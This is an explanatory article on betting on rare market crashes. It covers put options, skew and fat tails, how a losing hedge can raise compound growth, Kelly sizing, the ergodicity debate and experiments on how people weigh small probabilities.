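# Betting on rare events: when a bet that usually loses is worth making, and how such bets are judged

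## How a bet can be good although it usually loses

A tail event is a rare outcome far from the usual range, such as a stock-market crash. People can bet on one directly in financial markets. The tail buyer pays a small sum at regular intervals, usually gets nothing back, and collects a large sum if the crash comes. The tail seller earns the small sums in ordinary years and pays the large sum in a crash. Some buyers hope to profit from the crash. Others own shares and want to insure them, which the fund industry calls tail-risk hedging.

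The best-known advocate of buying crash protection is Nassim Taleb, a former options trader turned author and academic, who has long worked with Universa Investments, a fund that buys such protection for its clients. His critics, many of them financial economists and managers of large funds, say that crash bets cost more than they return because so many investors want the insurance. The two sides have argued for more than twenty years, and the dispute is hard to settle because the kind of crash that would show whether the buyers paid too much may come only once in a decade or two.

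### The trader who expected a rise and bet on a fall

People tend to confuse how likely a bet is to win with whether it is worth making. Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), a book about luck in trading, tells a story that separates the two, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Nassim Taleb*. Taleb was working in the New York office of a large investment house, where traders, salespeople and strategists met every week to exchange opinions. Someone asked for his view of the stock market, and he replied that there was about a 70% chance it would go up slightly over the next week.

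A colleague objected that Taleb had just boasted of being short a very large quantity of S&P 500 futures. Futures are contracts that fix today the price of a later sale, and a trader who is short has sold them and gains when the index falls. Taleb answered that he had not changed his mind and now felt like selling even more. The house strategist wanted to know whether he was bullish or bearish. In a later version, told in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020), the boss finds the short position and gets angry.

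The book supplies numbers. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising, by 1% on average, and a 30% chance of falling, by 10% on average. The expected return is the average of all possible returns, each weighted by its probability:

0.70 × (+1%) + 0.30 × (−10%) = 0.7% − 3.0% = −2.3%

A market with a 70% chance of rising 1% in a week and a 30% chance of falling 10% will probably rise, but its expected return is negative. A short position loses 1% in seven weeks out of ten and gains 10% in the other three, for an average gain of 2.3% a week. With moves of these sizes, the short position has a positive expected return whenever the chance of a fall exceeds one in eleven, so betting against the market can be worthwhile even for a trader who is 90% sure it will rise. The result also depends on the size of the fall. If the odds stayed at 70 to 30 but the average fall were 2% instead of 10%, the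 short position would lose money on average.

These figures are illustrative and extreme. A market with an expected return of −2.3% every week would lose about 70% of its value in a year, on average. Stock markets have risen over the long run, so a permanent short position in them has lost money. The story shows that a market can be both likely to rise and worth betting against in the same week. Whether both were true in the week of that meeting depends on the actual odds, which nobody could check.

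Taleb also argues that commentators build their reputations on how often they are right, while traders depend on how much money they make or lose, and someone who is right 70% of the time can still go broke.

### A put option, worked through

A short position in futures is a clumsy way to bet on a crash, because the loss keeps growing as long as the market rises. A put option avoids this problem because the buyer can lose no more than the price of the option. It is a contract that gives the buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. This right becomes valuable if the market price drops below the strike. The buyer pays the price of the option, called the premium, to the seller up front and cannot get it refunded, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission explains in *An Introduction to Options* (2026).

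With a contract on a stock index, unlike one on a single share, the seller pays the difference in cash instead of delivering stock in, for example, 500 companies. Each index point is usually worth $100, according to a primer from the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which clears American options trades.

The S&P 500 closed at 7,298.34, or about 7,300, on November 27, 2026, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). A three-month put with a strike of 5,840, which is 20% below 7,300, is out of the money, meaning that it pays only if the index falls below the strike. In this example, the buyer pays the seller a premium of 20 points, or $2,000, on the first day. That figure is invented but plausible. The payout depends on where the index stands when the contract ends.

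| Index at the end | Seller pays buyer | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,030 (up 10%) | nothing | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| 6,935 (down 5%) | nothing | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| 5,110 (down 30%) | $73,000 | +$71,000 | −$71,000 |
| 4,380 (down 40%) | $146,000 | +$144,000 | −$144,000 |

If the index falls 5%, the buyer has guessed the direction correctly but still loses the whole stake. If it falls 30%, it ends 730 points below the strike, and the seller owes 730 × $100, or $73,000. A 40% fall pays twice that. A binary bet, which pays a fixed sum if the index ends below 5,840 and nothing otherwise, would pay the same in both crashes. Taleb bases a formal argument about forecasting on this difference between the two kinds of bet.

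The buyer can never lose more than the $2,000, however high the index goes, because an option is a right and its holder can let it lapse. The seller has an obligation and can lose many times the premium. The premium is also the most the seller can earn, according to *Options*, a guide from the American brokerage regulator FINRA. Because an index cannot fall below zero, the OCC puts the limit of a put seller's loss at the full strike price, here $584,000, less the $2,000 premium. Traders often describe an option seller's loss as unlimited, which is true for somebody who sells a call, the right to buy, without owning the asset, since there is no limit to how high a price can rise.

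The buyer can sell the contract before the three months are up, and its price jumps when traders become frightened, even if the index is still above 5,840. Fear raises implied volatility, the size of future price swings that an option's price assumes. In *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, a letter to the *Financial Analysts Journal*, Taleb (2013) calculated that when implied volatility quadruples, an option with its strike at the current price becomes four times as valuable. An option with its strike ten standard deviations away (the standard deviation is the usual measure of the size of price swings) becomes 143 times as valuable. When the price jumps, FINRA warns, sellers' brokers can demand large additional deposits and close the position without notice if the money does not arrive, so a seller can go bust on a put that would have ended up worthless.

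### The vocabulary

The word "short" causes most of the confusion in this subject. To be short something is to have sold it, and to gain when its price falls. A trader who is short the market profits from a crash, and is therefore long the tail event. By contrast, a trader who is short the tail has sold crash insurance, for instance by selling the put in the table, and wants the market to stay calm or rise. The tail buyer is whoever receives money in a crash.

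Buyers steadily lose premiums while no tail event happens, a cost called the bleed. Somebody who buys the $2,000 put every quarter loses $8,000 a year, and after nine quiet years has spent $72,000, almost exactly what one 30% crash would pay. The experience is unpleasant enough to need managing. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site that reviewed *Fooled by Randomness*, notes that Taleb does not look at his performance reports unless the results cross a threshold he has set beforehand.

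Skewness is the lopsidedness of a set of outcomes. The put buyer's results have positive skew, with many small losses and a few large gains, and the seller's have negative skew. Aure's Notes summarise an extreme example of negative skew from the same book, a game in which a player has 999 chances in 1,000 of winning $1 and one chance in 1,000 of losing $10,000. The player loses about $9 a round on average, but has a 90% chance of winning all of the first hundred rounds and so looking skilled.

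Fat tails are a separate property, since a symmetrical distribution can have them. A distribution has fat tails when extreme outcomes are frequent and large enough to dominate the average. Adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand barely changes the group's average height, but adding the richest person may add more wealth than all the others have together. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows that, for a broad class of fat-tailed distributions, the sum of many observations is practically as likely to pass a very high level as the largest observation alone. Stock-market falls are distributed much more like wealth than like height, so an average taken over years without a crash can miss the losses that matter most.

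### Three claims that need different evidence

People arguing about crash bets often mix up three claims. Each can be true without the others, and Taleb has defended all three at various times.

**A bet can be good even though it usually loses**, as the trader claims, because its rare wins can more than cover its losses. The put in the table shows that how often a bet loses reveals little about whether it is good. Suppose that the index either falls 30% in a quarter or stays above the strike. The buyer breaks even if the crash comes once in about 36 quarters, or nine years. If it comes once in five years, the buyer gains $1,650 per contract on average and loses in 95% of quarters. If it comes once in twenty years, the buyer loses about $1,090 on average and loses in nearly 99% of quarters. A few years of results would not be enough to tell these two cases apart. Taleb goes further and says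 that an out-of-the-money option can be attractive with less than one chance in a thousand of ever paying off. This is true provided that the option then pays more than a thousand times the premium.

Showing that a bet is good although it usually loses requires only the correct probabilities and sizes of its outcomes. The rules of a casino game supply these, but in a market somebody has to estimate them. The rare, large outcome determines whether the bet gains or loses on average, and it is also the outcome with the fewest observations.

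**A bet with a negative average return can still improve the whole portfolio.** Homeowners buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average, since premiums have to cover the insurer's costs and profit as well as the claims. The put works in a similar way for an investor who owns $730,000 of shares that follow the index, the amount one contract covers. A 30% crash costs that investor $219,000 without the put and $148,000 with it, and the investor can't lose more than that in the quarter even if the index goes to zero. If crashes come once in twenty years, the put costs an average of about 0.6% of the holding a year, after subtracting what it pays back.

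Whether that is a good trade depends on how the hedge affects the whole portfolio. A portfolio that halves has to double to recover, so a hedge that makes the worst losses smaller can raise the compound growth rate by more than its cost lowers it. The relevant evidence is the whole portfolio's record with the hedge, compared with its record without it and with the cheap alternative of owning fewer shares and more cash. The hedge's own return doesn't show whether it improved the portfolio. Antti Ilmanen (2013) of the fund manager AQR, one of Taleb's main critics, thought Taleb's case was strongest on this point. Replying to Taleb's letter attacking his article, Ilmanen wrote that "average returns are not everything", that sellers of crash insurance suffer their losses at the worst possible time, and that Taleb could have rested his case on that.

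If the market sells rare-event bets too cheaply, buying them makes money on average, even for somebody with no shares to protect. Taleb has offered reasons why sellers might undercharge. In an essay on the financial crisis, Taleb (2010) wrote that a manager who collects a bonus every year has an incentive to take a high probability of small profits and a small probability of large losses, since the manager does not repay the earlier bonuses after a large loss. Taleb also holds that investors hate a long run of small losses more than an occasional large one, and that they give low-probability events too little weight. The standard view among economists is instead that people dislike losing money in bad times, so they overpay for insurance, and whoever sells it to them earns a reward for taking the risk.

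Reasons of this kind cannot settle a question about prices, which takes a record of what buyers paid for far out-of-the-money options and what the options returned. The record has to cover those options in particular, because Taleb agrees with his critics that options with strikes near the current price are expensive, and says he used to sell them. It also has to be very long. In Taleb's deliberately extreme example, an option twenty standard deviations out of the money returns 230,000 times its daily loss of premium if the move happens, enough to cover the losses of about nine hundred years of trading days. He concludes that more than 2,000 years of data without a crash like that of 1987 would be needed before anyone could call selling such options safe.

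Ilmanen agreed with Taleb that judging rare events conclusively takes a great deal of data and that a calm period can mislead. But a period can also contain more than its share of crashes, as the quarter-century that included both 1987 and 2008 may have done. Academic studies that include 1987 still found deeply negative long-run returns for buyers of out-of-the-money index options. If a few decades of data can't show that these options are overpriced, they can't show that the options are underpriced either, so Taleb's argument supports doubt about the price far better than it supports the claim that they are a bargain. Ilmanen asked whether Taleb would find the options attractive at any price and, if not, at what price they would become a bad deal.

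## A losing hedge that raises the growth of the whole portfolio

Insurance that loses money on average can still leave its buyer richer in the long run, and an invented market with only two kinds of year is enough to show how. Stocks return +12% with a probability of 90%, and otherwise they crash and return −40%. Each year's result is independent of the year before. The expected return is

0.90 × (+12%) + 0.10 × (−40%) = 10.8% − 4.0% = 6.8%

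Wealth grows more slowly than that because returns multiply rather than add. Nine good years and one crash, in any order, turn $100 into $100 × 1.12⁹ × 0.60 = $166, a compound growth rate of 5.2% a year.

The hedge is a one-year contract that expires worthless in a good year and pays back nine times its price in a crash. A dollar spent on it returns 90 cents on average, so its expected return is −10%. Every January, an investor rebalances to hold 3% of wealth in the hedge and 97% in stocks. The table compares this investor with one who owns only stocks and one who holds the 3% in cash that earns nothing.

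| Portfolio | Good year | Crash year | Average return | Compound growth | $100 after nine good years and a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% stocks | +12.0% | −40.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% | $166 |
| 97% stocks, 3% cash | +11.6% | −38.8% | 6.6% | 5.1% | $165 |
| 97% stocks, 3% hedge | +8.6% | −14.8% | 6.3% | 6.0% | $180 |

The hedge lowers the average return by half a percentage point but raises the growth rate by 0.8 of a point. It costs the investor 3% of wealth in each good year, and nine such years leave the portfolio 24% smaller than it would have been. In the crash, the hedged investor keeps 85 cents of each dollar, 42% more than the 60 cents kept by an investor with only stocks. Since 0.76 × 1.42 is 1.08, the hedged investor finishes the decade 8% ahead.

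The hedge raises the portfolio's growth because it pays out when the investor's wealth is low. It pays 27 cents per dollar of starting wealth when the stocks have shrunk to 58 cents, which raises the investor's wealth by almost half. In a good year, the same 27 cents would raise it by only a quarter. The investor then puts the payout into stocks, where it compounds. The gain doesn't depend on skill at market timing, since stocks in the example are no more likely to rise after a crash than after a good year.

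### The condition a hedge has to meet

A short derivation shows how bad the hedge's own return can be before it stops helping. Write R for the portfolio's gross return, which is 1.12 in a good year and 0.60 in a crash, and H for the hedge's gross return, which is 0 or 9. Moving a small fraction x of wealth from the portfolio into the hedge changes the gross return from R to

R + x(H − R) = R × [1 + x(H/R − 1)]

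Compound growth depends on the average logarithm of the gross return, because logarithms turn the product of yearly returns into a sum. Moving a small fraction x of the portfolio into the hedge changes the logarithm of the return by approximately x(H/R − 1), where H is the gross return of the hedge and R is that of the rest of the portfolio. A small hedge therefore raises growth if the average of H/R exceeds 1.

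Dividing by R gives more weight to money that arrives when the portfolio is down. A dollar counts for 1/0.60, or 1.67, in a crash and for 1/1.12, or 0.89, in a good year. For the hedge in the table, the average is 0.90 × 0/1.12 + 0.10 × 9/0.60 = 1.5, well above the required 1. Any payback above six times the stake would pass, so the hedge could have an expected return just above −40% and still raise growth. That threshold applies only to a very small hedge. A 3% position needs a payback of about 6.9 times the stake to leave growth unchanged, because each extra dollar of protection is worth less than the one before.

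That −40% is also the size of the crash because, for a hedge that pays only in a crash, the condition is that the probability of the crash times the payback must exceed the share of wealth that survives the crash. If crashes cost 20% instead of 40%, the buyer could accept an expected loss of only 20% on the hedge.

The hedge lowers growth if the chance of a crash each year is 5% instead of 10%. Stocks alone then grow at 8.6%, and adding the 3% hedge reduces that to 7.3%. The hedge's average H/R is 0.75, which is below 1, so even a tiny position would lower growth. A hedge with a ninefold payback raises growth only if crashes come more often than once in fifteen years, and even thirty years of history may not show whether they do. With a 10% chance of a crash each year, 18% of thirty-year periods contain at most one crash, and with a 5% chance, 19% contain three or more.

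### Kelly and the size of the bet

Judging bets by compound growth goes back to John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, who showed in 1956 that a gambler who reinvests all winnings should stake the amount that maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. For a single bet with fixed odds, that amount is a share of wealth equal to the edge (the average profit per dollar staked) divided by the odds, as Ziemba (2016) explains in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*.

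Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. The edge is 20 cents on the dollar, so Kelly's rule is to bet 20% of current wealth on every toss, and wealth then grows by about 2% a toss. Betting 40% doubles the average gain, from 4% to 8% a toss, but over many tosses wealth slowly shrinks.

Kelly's rule sets small stakes for good bets on rare events. In Ziemba's examples, a bettor with a 14% edge stakes 14% of wealth at even money but only 2.8% at odds of five to one. In the more extreme case of a lottery, a player could gain an edge of 82.7% by choosing numbers that few others pick, but the rule would still allow only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth. Most of that edge comes from the jackpot and second prize, so the player would need to play for millions of years to have a high probability of a large gain.

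The hedge in the table loses money on average, so a Kelly bettor who owned nothing else would not buy it. A Kelly bettor who also owns stocks would put 3.6% of wealth in it, which raises the portfolio's growth to its maximum of just over 6.0%. With about 8% in the hedge, growth is the same as with none, and with 10% it falls to 4.5%.

Taleb prefers Kelly's rule to standard portfolio theory but has reservations about it, because it requires a known worst case, as in a casino, and some precise knowledge of average future returns. In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, he, Donald Geman and Hélyette Geman start instead from a limit on losses, which an investor can enforce by buying options, and assume as little as possible about everything else. The result is what Taleb calls a barbell, with part of the money in the safest assets available and the rest in very risky ones.

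### Spitznagel's volatility tax

Mark Spitznagel founded Universa in 2007 and built its business on the growth argument. *Not All Risk Mitigation Is Created Equal* (Spitznagel, 2017), the first in a series of papers on what he calls safe havens, uses the term "volatility tax" for the gap between average return and compound growth. For example, a portfolio that doubles one year and halves the next has an average annual return of 25% but ends where it started. Spitznagel judges protection by how much it reduces this tax, so its value depends on the portfolio it protects.

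Spitznagel compared three simplified kinds of protection over the twenty calendar years to 2016. One earned a steady 2% a year after inflation. Another, which he called "alpha", earned 20% in years when the S&P 500 lost 15% or more, 10% in years of smaller losses and 5% in the rest. The third, "insurance", made a profit of 900% in the two years when the index lost 15% or more and lost the entire stake in each of the other eighteen, so its average return was zero.

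He put 10% of the portfolio into each of the first two and 3% into the insurance, with the rest in the S&P 500. Compared with owning the index alone, the steady asset lowered growth by 0.17 of a percentage point a year, while alpha raised it by 0.18 and the insurance by 0.67. Spitznagel calculated that 3% in a steady asset would have had to earn almost 30% every year to match the insurance. In the two-outcome market, the figure is 29.6%.

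In *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers* (2017), a later paper in the series, Spitznagel calculated how much the insurance could lose before it stopped helping the portfolio. Over the ten years to 2016, it could have lost about 30% a year on average, and the portfolio would have done no worse than the index. For the same to be true over the past century, the average loss could have been only about 20% a year. He also warned that buying too much insurance lowers the portfolio's growth.

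These calculations support the claim about the portfolio effect but provide little evidence about prices. Spitznagel chose the crash payoff after the fact, adjusting it for each period so that the insurance broke even, in effect assuming that the market sold it at a fair price. He defended the assumption as probably fairly good, but wrote that only investors with significant expertise could expect to get such a payoff, and that the margin for error was very likely too thin for naive imitators. None of the figures are Universa's own results, and price records would be needed to show whether real put options were ever this cheap.

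Spitznagel's book *Safe Haven* (2021) extends the theory. According to a review at Hedge Fund Alpha, it uses Kelly's rule to size the hedges and also looks at the fifth percentile of outcomes, a result worse than all but one in twenty. In the two-outcome market over thirty years, that is a run with six crashes, which turns $100 into $71 in stocks alone and into $280 in the portfolio with the 3% hedge.

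### Selling some of the stocks instead

An investor who fears a crash can own fewer stocks instead of paying for options. Spitznagel therefore also compared a portfolio of 97% stocks and 3% insurance with a conventional mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The insurance could have lost an average of about 55% a year over the past century, and the insured portfolio would still have done as well as the conventional mix. But much of that margin must come from owning 97% stocks instead of 60% in a century when stocks far outperformed bonds.

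Taleb answers in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that any calculation of the cost of insurance should count the returns on assets the buyer would not have owned uninsured. He says that he and many other investors would have stayed out of the market, or added no money to it, without protection. The argument holds for those investors, but not for someone who would have owned the same stocks anyway.

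Cash can also be treated as a hedge, and it has a cost. In the two-outcome market, moving a dollar from stocks into cash that earns nothing costs 12 cents in a good year and saves 40 cents in a crash, which is 3.3 cents of protection for each cent given up. If the cash earns 4%, it gives 5.5 cents of protection for each cent. Moving the dollar into the ninefold hedge costs $1.12 in a good year and gains $8.40 in a crash, or 7.5 cents for each cent. These ratios don't depend on the probability of a crash, so the hedge is cheaper protection than cash even when crashes are rare.

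Suppose that an investor refuses to lose more than about 15% in a crash. The portfolio with 3% in the hedge meets that limit and grows at 6.0%. The investor could also meet it by holding about 43% in stocks and the rest in cash earning 4%, but that portfolio grows at 5.0%. If the chance of a crash is only 5%, growth is 7.3% with the hedge and 6.2% with the cash. In that case the hedge is worth buying for an investor who would otherwise sell more than half of their stocks, but not for one content to hold only stocks.

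All this depends on the ninefold payback. A hedge that paid back less than about 6.8 times would protect the portfolio less well than cash earning 4%. Cash also protects against a slow decline, in which a far out-of-the-money put may expire worthless year after year.

### The shipowner's insurance

Ole Peters, a physicist, and Alexander Adamou have used the same arithmetic to explain why insurance exists, which is a puzzle because the customer loses on average exactly what the insurer gains. The usual explanation, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738, is that people maximise average utility, the usefulness of money to them, and that an extra dollar is less useful to a rich person than to a poor one.

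Peters and Adamou (2015), in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, rework an example of Bernoulli's. A shipowner worth $100,000 expects to gain $4,000 from a month's voyage, but has a 5% chance of losing the ship, which would cost $30,000 to replace. An insurer offers to cover the ship and the lost profit, $34,000 in all, for $1,800. The expected claim is 5% of $34,000, or $1,700, so the owner loses $100 a month on average by insuring. Yet insuring raises the growth rate of the owner's wealth from 1.9% to 2.2% a month. The insurer's wealth, initially $1 million, also grows faster, by about 0.007% a month.

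Any fee between roughly $1,730 and $2,040 would raise both growth rates. At the "fair" price of $1,700 the insurer's growth rate is negative, and an insurer that kept selling at that price would eventually go bankrupt. This range exists because the insurer is ten times richer, so the same loss does it less damage. Ships usually sink one at a time, while a market crash triggers every put at once, so sellers of crash insurance would probably want a larger margin than sellers of ship insurance. That narrows the range of prices that suit both sides.

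Peters and Adamou go much further, proposing that people maximise growth over time and that economists can do without utility. They argue that an expected value is an average over many parallel copies of the shipowner who pool their gains and losses, whereas the real owner lives through one sequence of voyages. A process is ergodic if its average over time equals its average across such copies, and growing wealth is not ergodic. They concede that, when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, their formula is identical to Bernoulli's with the logarithm as the utility function. They claim that their contribution is to derive the logarithm from how wealth grows rather than from anybody's psychology.

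Economists have mostly been unpersuaded. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs no parallel universes. It weighs the possible results of a decision that somebody may face only once, as everyone does when planning for an uncertain future. They also describe a case in which the growth rule goes wrong. A person with $10,000 plays three rounds of one of two games. In the first game, each round is certain to divide the player's wealth by 1,000. In the second, each round has a one in 10,000 chance of taking nearly all the player's wealth, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. The second game ends with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time, and nearly everyone would choose it. But if the rare loss is close enough to total, the first game has the higher average growth rate. The example is contrived, but it shows that under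 the growth rule one sufficiently ruinous outcome can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects that the approach adds nothing to Kelly's work and has produced few testable predictions. He asks how it would apply to the standard economic problem of a person who earns, spends and saves at different ages. Doctor and colleagues also stress that people need money along the way and do not simply maximise their final wealth. This matters for crash hedges because a pension fund has to keep paying pensions while it waits for the crash.

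At least one experiment has tested the growth theory. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues (2021) had people choose between gambles that either added to their money or multiplied it. Participants behaved as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when the gambles were multiplicative and close to linear utility when they were additive, as the theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten of each participant's 312 choices counted towards the payment, which could not exceed about $560, so wealth did not multiply freely. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to assess, and that alone can make people more cautious.

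### Samuelson against growth as everyone's goal

The economist Paul Samuelson had objected to the growth rule decades earlier. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he agreed that over a long sequence an investor who maximises growth is "virtually certain" to end up richer than one who follows another rule. But he denied that everyone should therefore maximise growth, however many years they invest.

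Samuelson explained why in letters to Ziemba, using three imaginary investors. Each can split their money between cash and a stock that is equally likely to turn a dollar into $4 or 25 cents. Dick has logarithmic utility, like Kelly's gambler, and puts half his money in the stock. Tom is bolder and puts in all of his. Harriet is more cautious and puts in two-ninths of hers.

Dick's wealth grows by 25% a period and Harriet's by 18%, so Dick will almost certainly end up richer. But ten bad results in a row would leave Dick with less than 1% of his money, while Harriet would still have 16% of hers. Harriet minds such outcomes so much that Dick's portfolio is worth no more to her than holding cash, while her own is worth as much to her as a certain gain of 11% a period. The gap between these two values compounds the longer they play. Peters and Adamou (2018) argue instead, in *The time interpretation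 of expected utility theory*, that somebody like Harriet is certain to lose actual utility over time. The two sides disagree about whether it is reasonable for her to still care about disasters whose probability approaches zero as the game goes on.

Ziemba, who defends Kelly's rule, accepts that Samuelson was right about the mathematics. He simulated 700 successive bets, each with a 14% edge, a thousand times. Starting with $1,000, the Kelly bettor finished with a median of $17,269, with more than $100,000 in 166 runs, and with $18 in the worst run. Betting half as much reduced the median to $8,043 and raised the worst result to $145. Ziemba recommends smaller bets to people who want more security. He also cites Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who noted that Kelly's rule is the right one in the long run for people who value their rate of growth rather than the final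 sum.

The hedge's advantage can take a very long time to appear. In the two-outcome market with a 10% chance of a crash each year, the investor with the 3% hedge ends up behind the one with only stocks in 41% of thirty-year periods, those with two crashes or fewer. After a century, the hedged investor is behind about one time in five. There is a 4% chance that a thirty-year period has no crash, in which case $100 grows to about $3,000 in stocks and only $1,200 with the hedge.

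Samuelson's objection changes the price each investor should be willing to pay for a losing hedge, but it doesn't make the hedge irrational. An investor who cares only about average wealth would move money from stocks into the hedge only if it paid back more than 10.7 times the stake, and so would reject the ninefold one. Tom would want about eight times. Dick's threshold is six, the growth condition's figure. Harriet, who rejects the growth rule as too risky, would buy at any payback above 3.5 times, where the expected return is −65%.

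## Experiments on how people weigh small probabilities

Psychology partly determines what investors pay for a hedge that usually loses, so they may pay more or less than they should. Taleb holds that people give rare events too little weight, which would lead sellers to charge too little for insuring against them. The best-known theory of how people choose between risky options predicts that people give rare events too much weight. Experiments have found both, depending largely on whether the experimenter states the odds or people have to learn them by watching what happens.

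### Stated odds

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. According to *The Psychology of Tail Events* (Barberis, 2013), people typically prefer one chance in a thousand of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, but they would also rather pay $5 than face one chance in a thousand of losing $5,000. The first gamble gains $5 on average and the second loses $5. Someone who simply disliked risk would buy the insurance and refuse the lottery ticket.

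Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which measures how much the outcome influences the choice. For unlikely outcomes, the weight is higher than the probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the weights a formula:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and γ (gamma) sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If γ is 1, they are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, so a 1% chance of a gain has a weight of

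0.0603 / (0.0603 + 0.9939)^1.64 = 0.0603 / 1.090 = 0.055

"Advances in Prospect Theory" (1992) estimated that a 1% chance of winning a prize influences people's choices as much as a 5.5% chance should. The distortion grows as the chance shrinks, so a 0.1% chance counts as 1.4%, fourteen times its probability. Likely outcomes get too little weight, with a 50% chance counting as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%. The parameter that sets the strength of the distortion, γ, is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, where values closer to 1 mean less distortion. A 1% chance of a loss therefore counts as 4%.

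The 1979 version of prospect theory gave extra weight to every unlikely outcome, which implied that people would sometimes choose a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative. The 1992 version ranks the outcomes and gives extra weight only to those at or near the extremes. In a lottery with a 1% chance of the top prize and a 1% chance of the second prize, the top prize gets a weight of 5.5% and the second prize 2.6%. A stock-market crash is an extreme outcome, so the theory predicts that people who know the odds of a crash will overpay for protection against it.

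The people in these experiments know that the chance is 1% because the experimenter has told them, so a decision weight is not an estimate of how likely something is.

### Odds learned by drawing

Most risks come without stated odds. A parent who reads about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis learns that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever. A doctor knows that figure too but has also vaccinated many children and seen hardly any side effects, so the two may disagree about how much the risk matters.

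Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether people choose differently when they read the odds of a gamble than when they learn about it by sampling its outcomes. They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked for free before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. In each group, 25 students saw each pair of gambles.

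| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble, odds stated | Took the gamble, odds sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
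| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

The choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 is a small insurance problem, with a premium slightly below the average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who knew the odds, 64% paid the premium, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. The differences in the other rows also fit the idea that people who sample give the rare outcome too little weight, although the difference in the last row could be due to chance.

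Much of the effect follows from how few draws the students made. They drew a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each button. The chance that seven draws all miss a 10% outcome is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Eighteen of the 25 students who faced a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw that outcome. Similarly, an investor who has spent seven years in a market with a 10% chance of crashing each year has a 48% chance of never having seen a crash.

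Larger samples mislead people too. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, 285 will see that outcome twice, the correct frequency. Another 392 will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more. The frequency is right on average, but more people see the outcome too rarely than too often.

The students' choices reflected the outcomes they had drawn. All twelve who saw the loss of 32 less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other thirteen. The students also relied more on their later draws, which seldom include a rare event. They chose the option with the better average in the second half of their draws 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first half.

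Unlike the students who sampled, traders do not get free draws. But in an earlier experiment, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had people choose repeatedly between the same two buttons for real money, and their choice percentages were close to those of the students.

### How much of the gap is missing information

Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices consistent with overweighting rare events were 9.7 percentage points less common when people sampled the options than when they read descriptions of them, or 13.4 points on a second measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing, as an insurance premium is, and small or absent when both were risky. It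 also grew as the rare event became rarer.

In 36% of the sampled trials, people had missed at least one possible outcome. In those trials, they chose the option with the better average in their own sample 89% of the time, while people who knew the odds chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. Those who sampled were therefore making fairly sensible choices from incomplete data. Someone whose sample contains no crash may be willing to insure against crashes but has no reason to think they happen.

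Researchers still dispute how much of the gap remains when people have complete information. Wulff and colleagues collected experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by requiring 100 draws or by making the draws match the true odds exactly. The average gap in these was still 14.8 points, though it ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. This average should probably be compared with the 20-point gap for choices that include a sure thing, since most experiments that controlled the samples used such choices. By that comparison, missing information accounts for less than half of the gap. Some of the methods had side effects that make the results hard to interpret.

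Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, reached a different conclusion. They represented each gamble as a deck of cards in two colours. Some people read the percentage of each colour, some turned over every card once, and others saw only part of the deck. The overall gap was 9.35 points, almost the same as the average in the meta-analysis. The only cause that was statistically significant by itself was that the rare colour turned up too seldom in the part of the deck that people saw. Those who turned over every card gave rare outcomes almost exactly the same extra weight as those who read the percentages. There was weaker evidence that people gave good rare outcomes less weight when they had to remember the cards without a written record.

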